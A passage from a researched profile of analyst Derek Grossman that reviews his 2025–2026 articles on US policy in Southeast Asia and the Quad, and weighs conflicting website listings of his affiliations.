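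Meanwhile, Washington was pursuing minerals and supply chains. It had signed minerals agreements with Cambodia, Malaysia and Thailand in October 2025 and was pressing Indonesia for access to nickel and copper. It had reportedly considered dealing with both the junta and rebel groups in Myanmar to obtain rare earths. Grossman suggested that Laos might be next, because it has mineral deposits and faced a 40 per cent tariff that it wanted reduced.

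He predicted that friendly governments would seek other partners and hedge more towards China, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar would benefit because the United States had stopped pressing them on values. He expected China to gain the most in the end.

The argument is least convincing on trust, which he calls America's most valuable strategic asset in the region. He also describes Southeast Asian governments as "hard-nosed and transactional, not sentimental". Such governments should judge Washington by what it delivers, and by his own account it was delivering a lot to the Philippines. He could reply that they also want to know whether the aid will last, which seems right. But he doesn't name a government that had already moved away from Washington for this reason, so the article is mostly a forecast.

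His other three articles for Fulcrum are similar. He credited Trump with some notable wins in Southeast Asia in 2025 and saw some good in the administration's overtures, but criticised its tariffs and unpredictability. He also argued that domestic problems would increasingly limit Trump's diplomacy.

On 23 April 2026 Foreign Policy published Grossman's article "The Quad is on the Brink of Extinction", about the grouping of the United States, India, Japan and Australia. Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, cited it in a paper on the Quad's prospects, along with "The incredible shrinking Quad", an article that had raised the alarm before Grossman, in September 2025. DW also cited him, but it reported the more hopeful view that the Quad might benefit if Secretary of State Marco Rubio, rather than Trump, represented the United States in India.

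This differs from his claim in November 2024 that the growth of America's alliances did not depend on politics in Washington. He may have changed his mind after watching Trump's first year. The two positions are also compatible if fear of China still drives these countries to cooperate, but increasingly with one another. His 2026 articles for The Business Times suggest this second explanation. In April he wrote about the part that Singapore and Japan, which had just upgraded their relations, could play in a changing region. In August he described Japan as an emerging "regional security power broker". Cherington, in *Decoding China's Influence in the Indo‑Pacific*, summarises an undated podcast interview in which Grossman stressed how differently countries in the region respond to China, depending on their history, geography and interests.

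### Current and outdated profiles

In the summer of 2026, several organizations' websites still listed Grossman as working at RAND. CNAS's profile did so in June, ten months after CNAS had called him a former RAND analyst. Lawfare still gave his RAND title in July, as did 38 North (a website about North Korea) and the Lowy Institute (an Australian think tank) in August.

The CNAS announcement is the better source, even though several pages contradict it. A page that gives him a RAND title may be out of date, but people rarely write "former" until someone has left. The announcement also has a date, and CNAS wrote it specifically to introduce him. The CNAS profile shares most of its wording with the 2022 USCC note, so the staff probably posted it with the border report and never replaced it.

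Grossman has probably left his post as a visiting senior fellow at ISEAS in Singapore. Eco-Business still listed him in that role on 31 July 2026, but Fulcrum, which refers to it in the past tense, is more reliable because it belongs to the institute. His USC page has a note inviting staff to update their own profiles, so the university probably maintains the heading and leaves the biography to him. That would explain why only the heading has his newer title.

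Grossman's latest known article, on Japan, appeared in The Business Times on 13 August 2026. The newspaper's description of him is undated and may have been written for his April article, but it matches the CNAS announcement on both USC and Indo-Pacific Solutions. No later byline or announcement seems to have appeared by early December 2026. He most likely still held both roles then, although a new job could take some months to appear in a byline.
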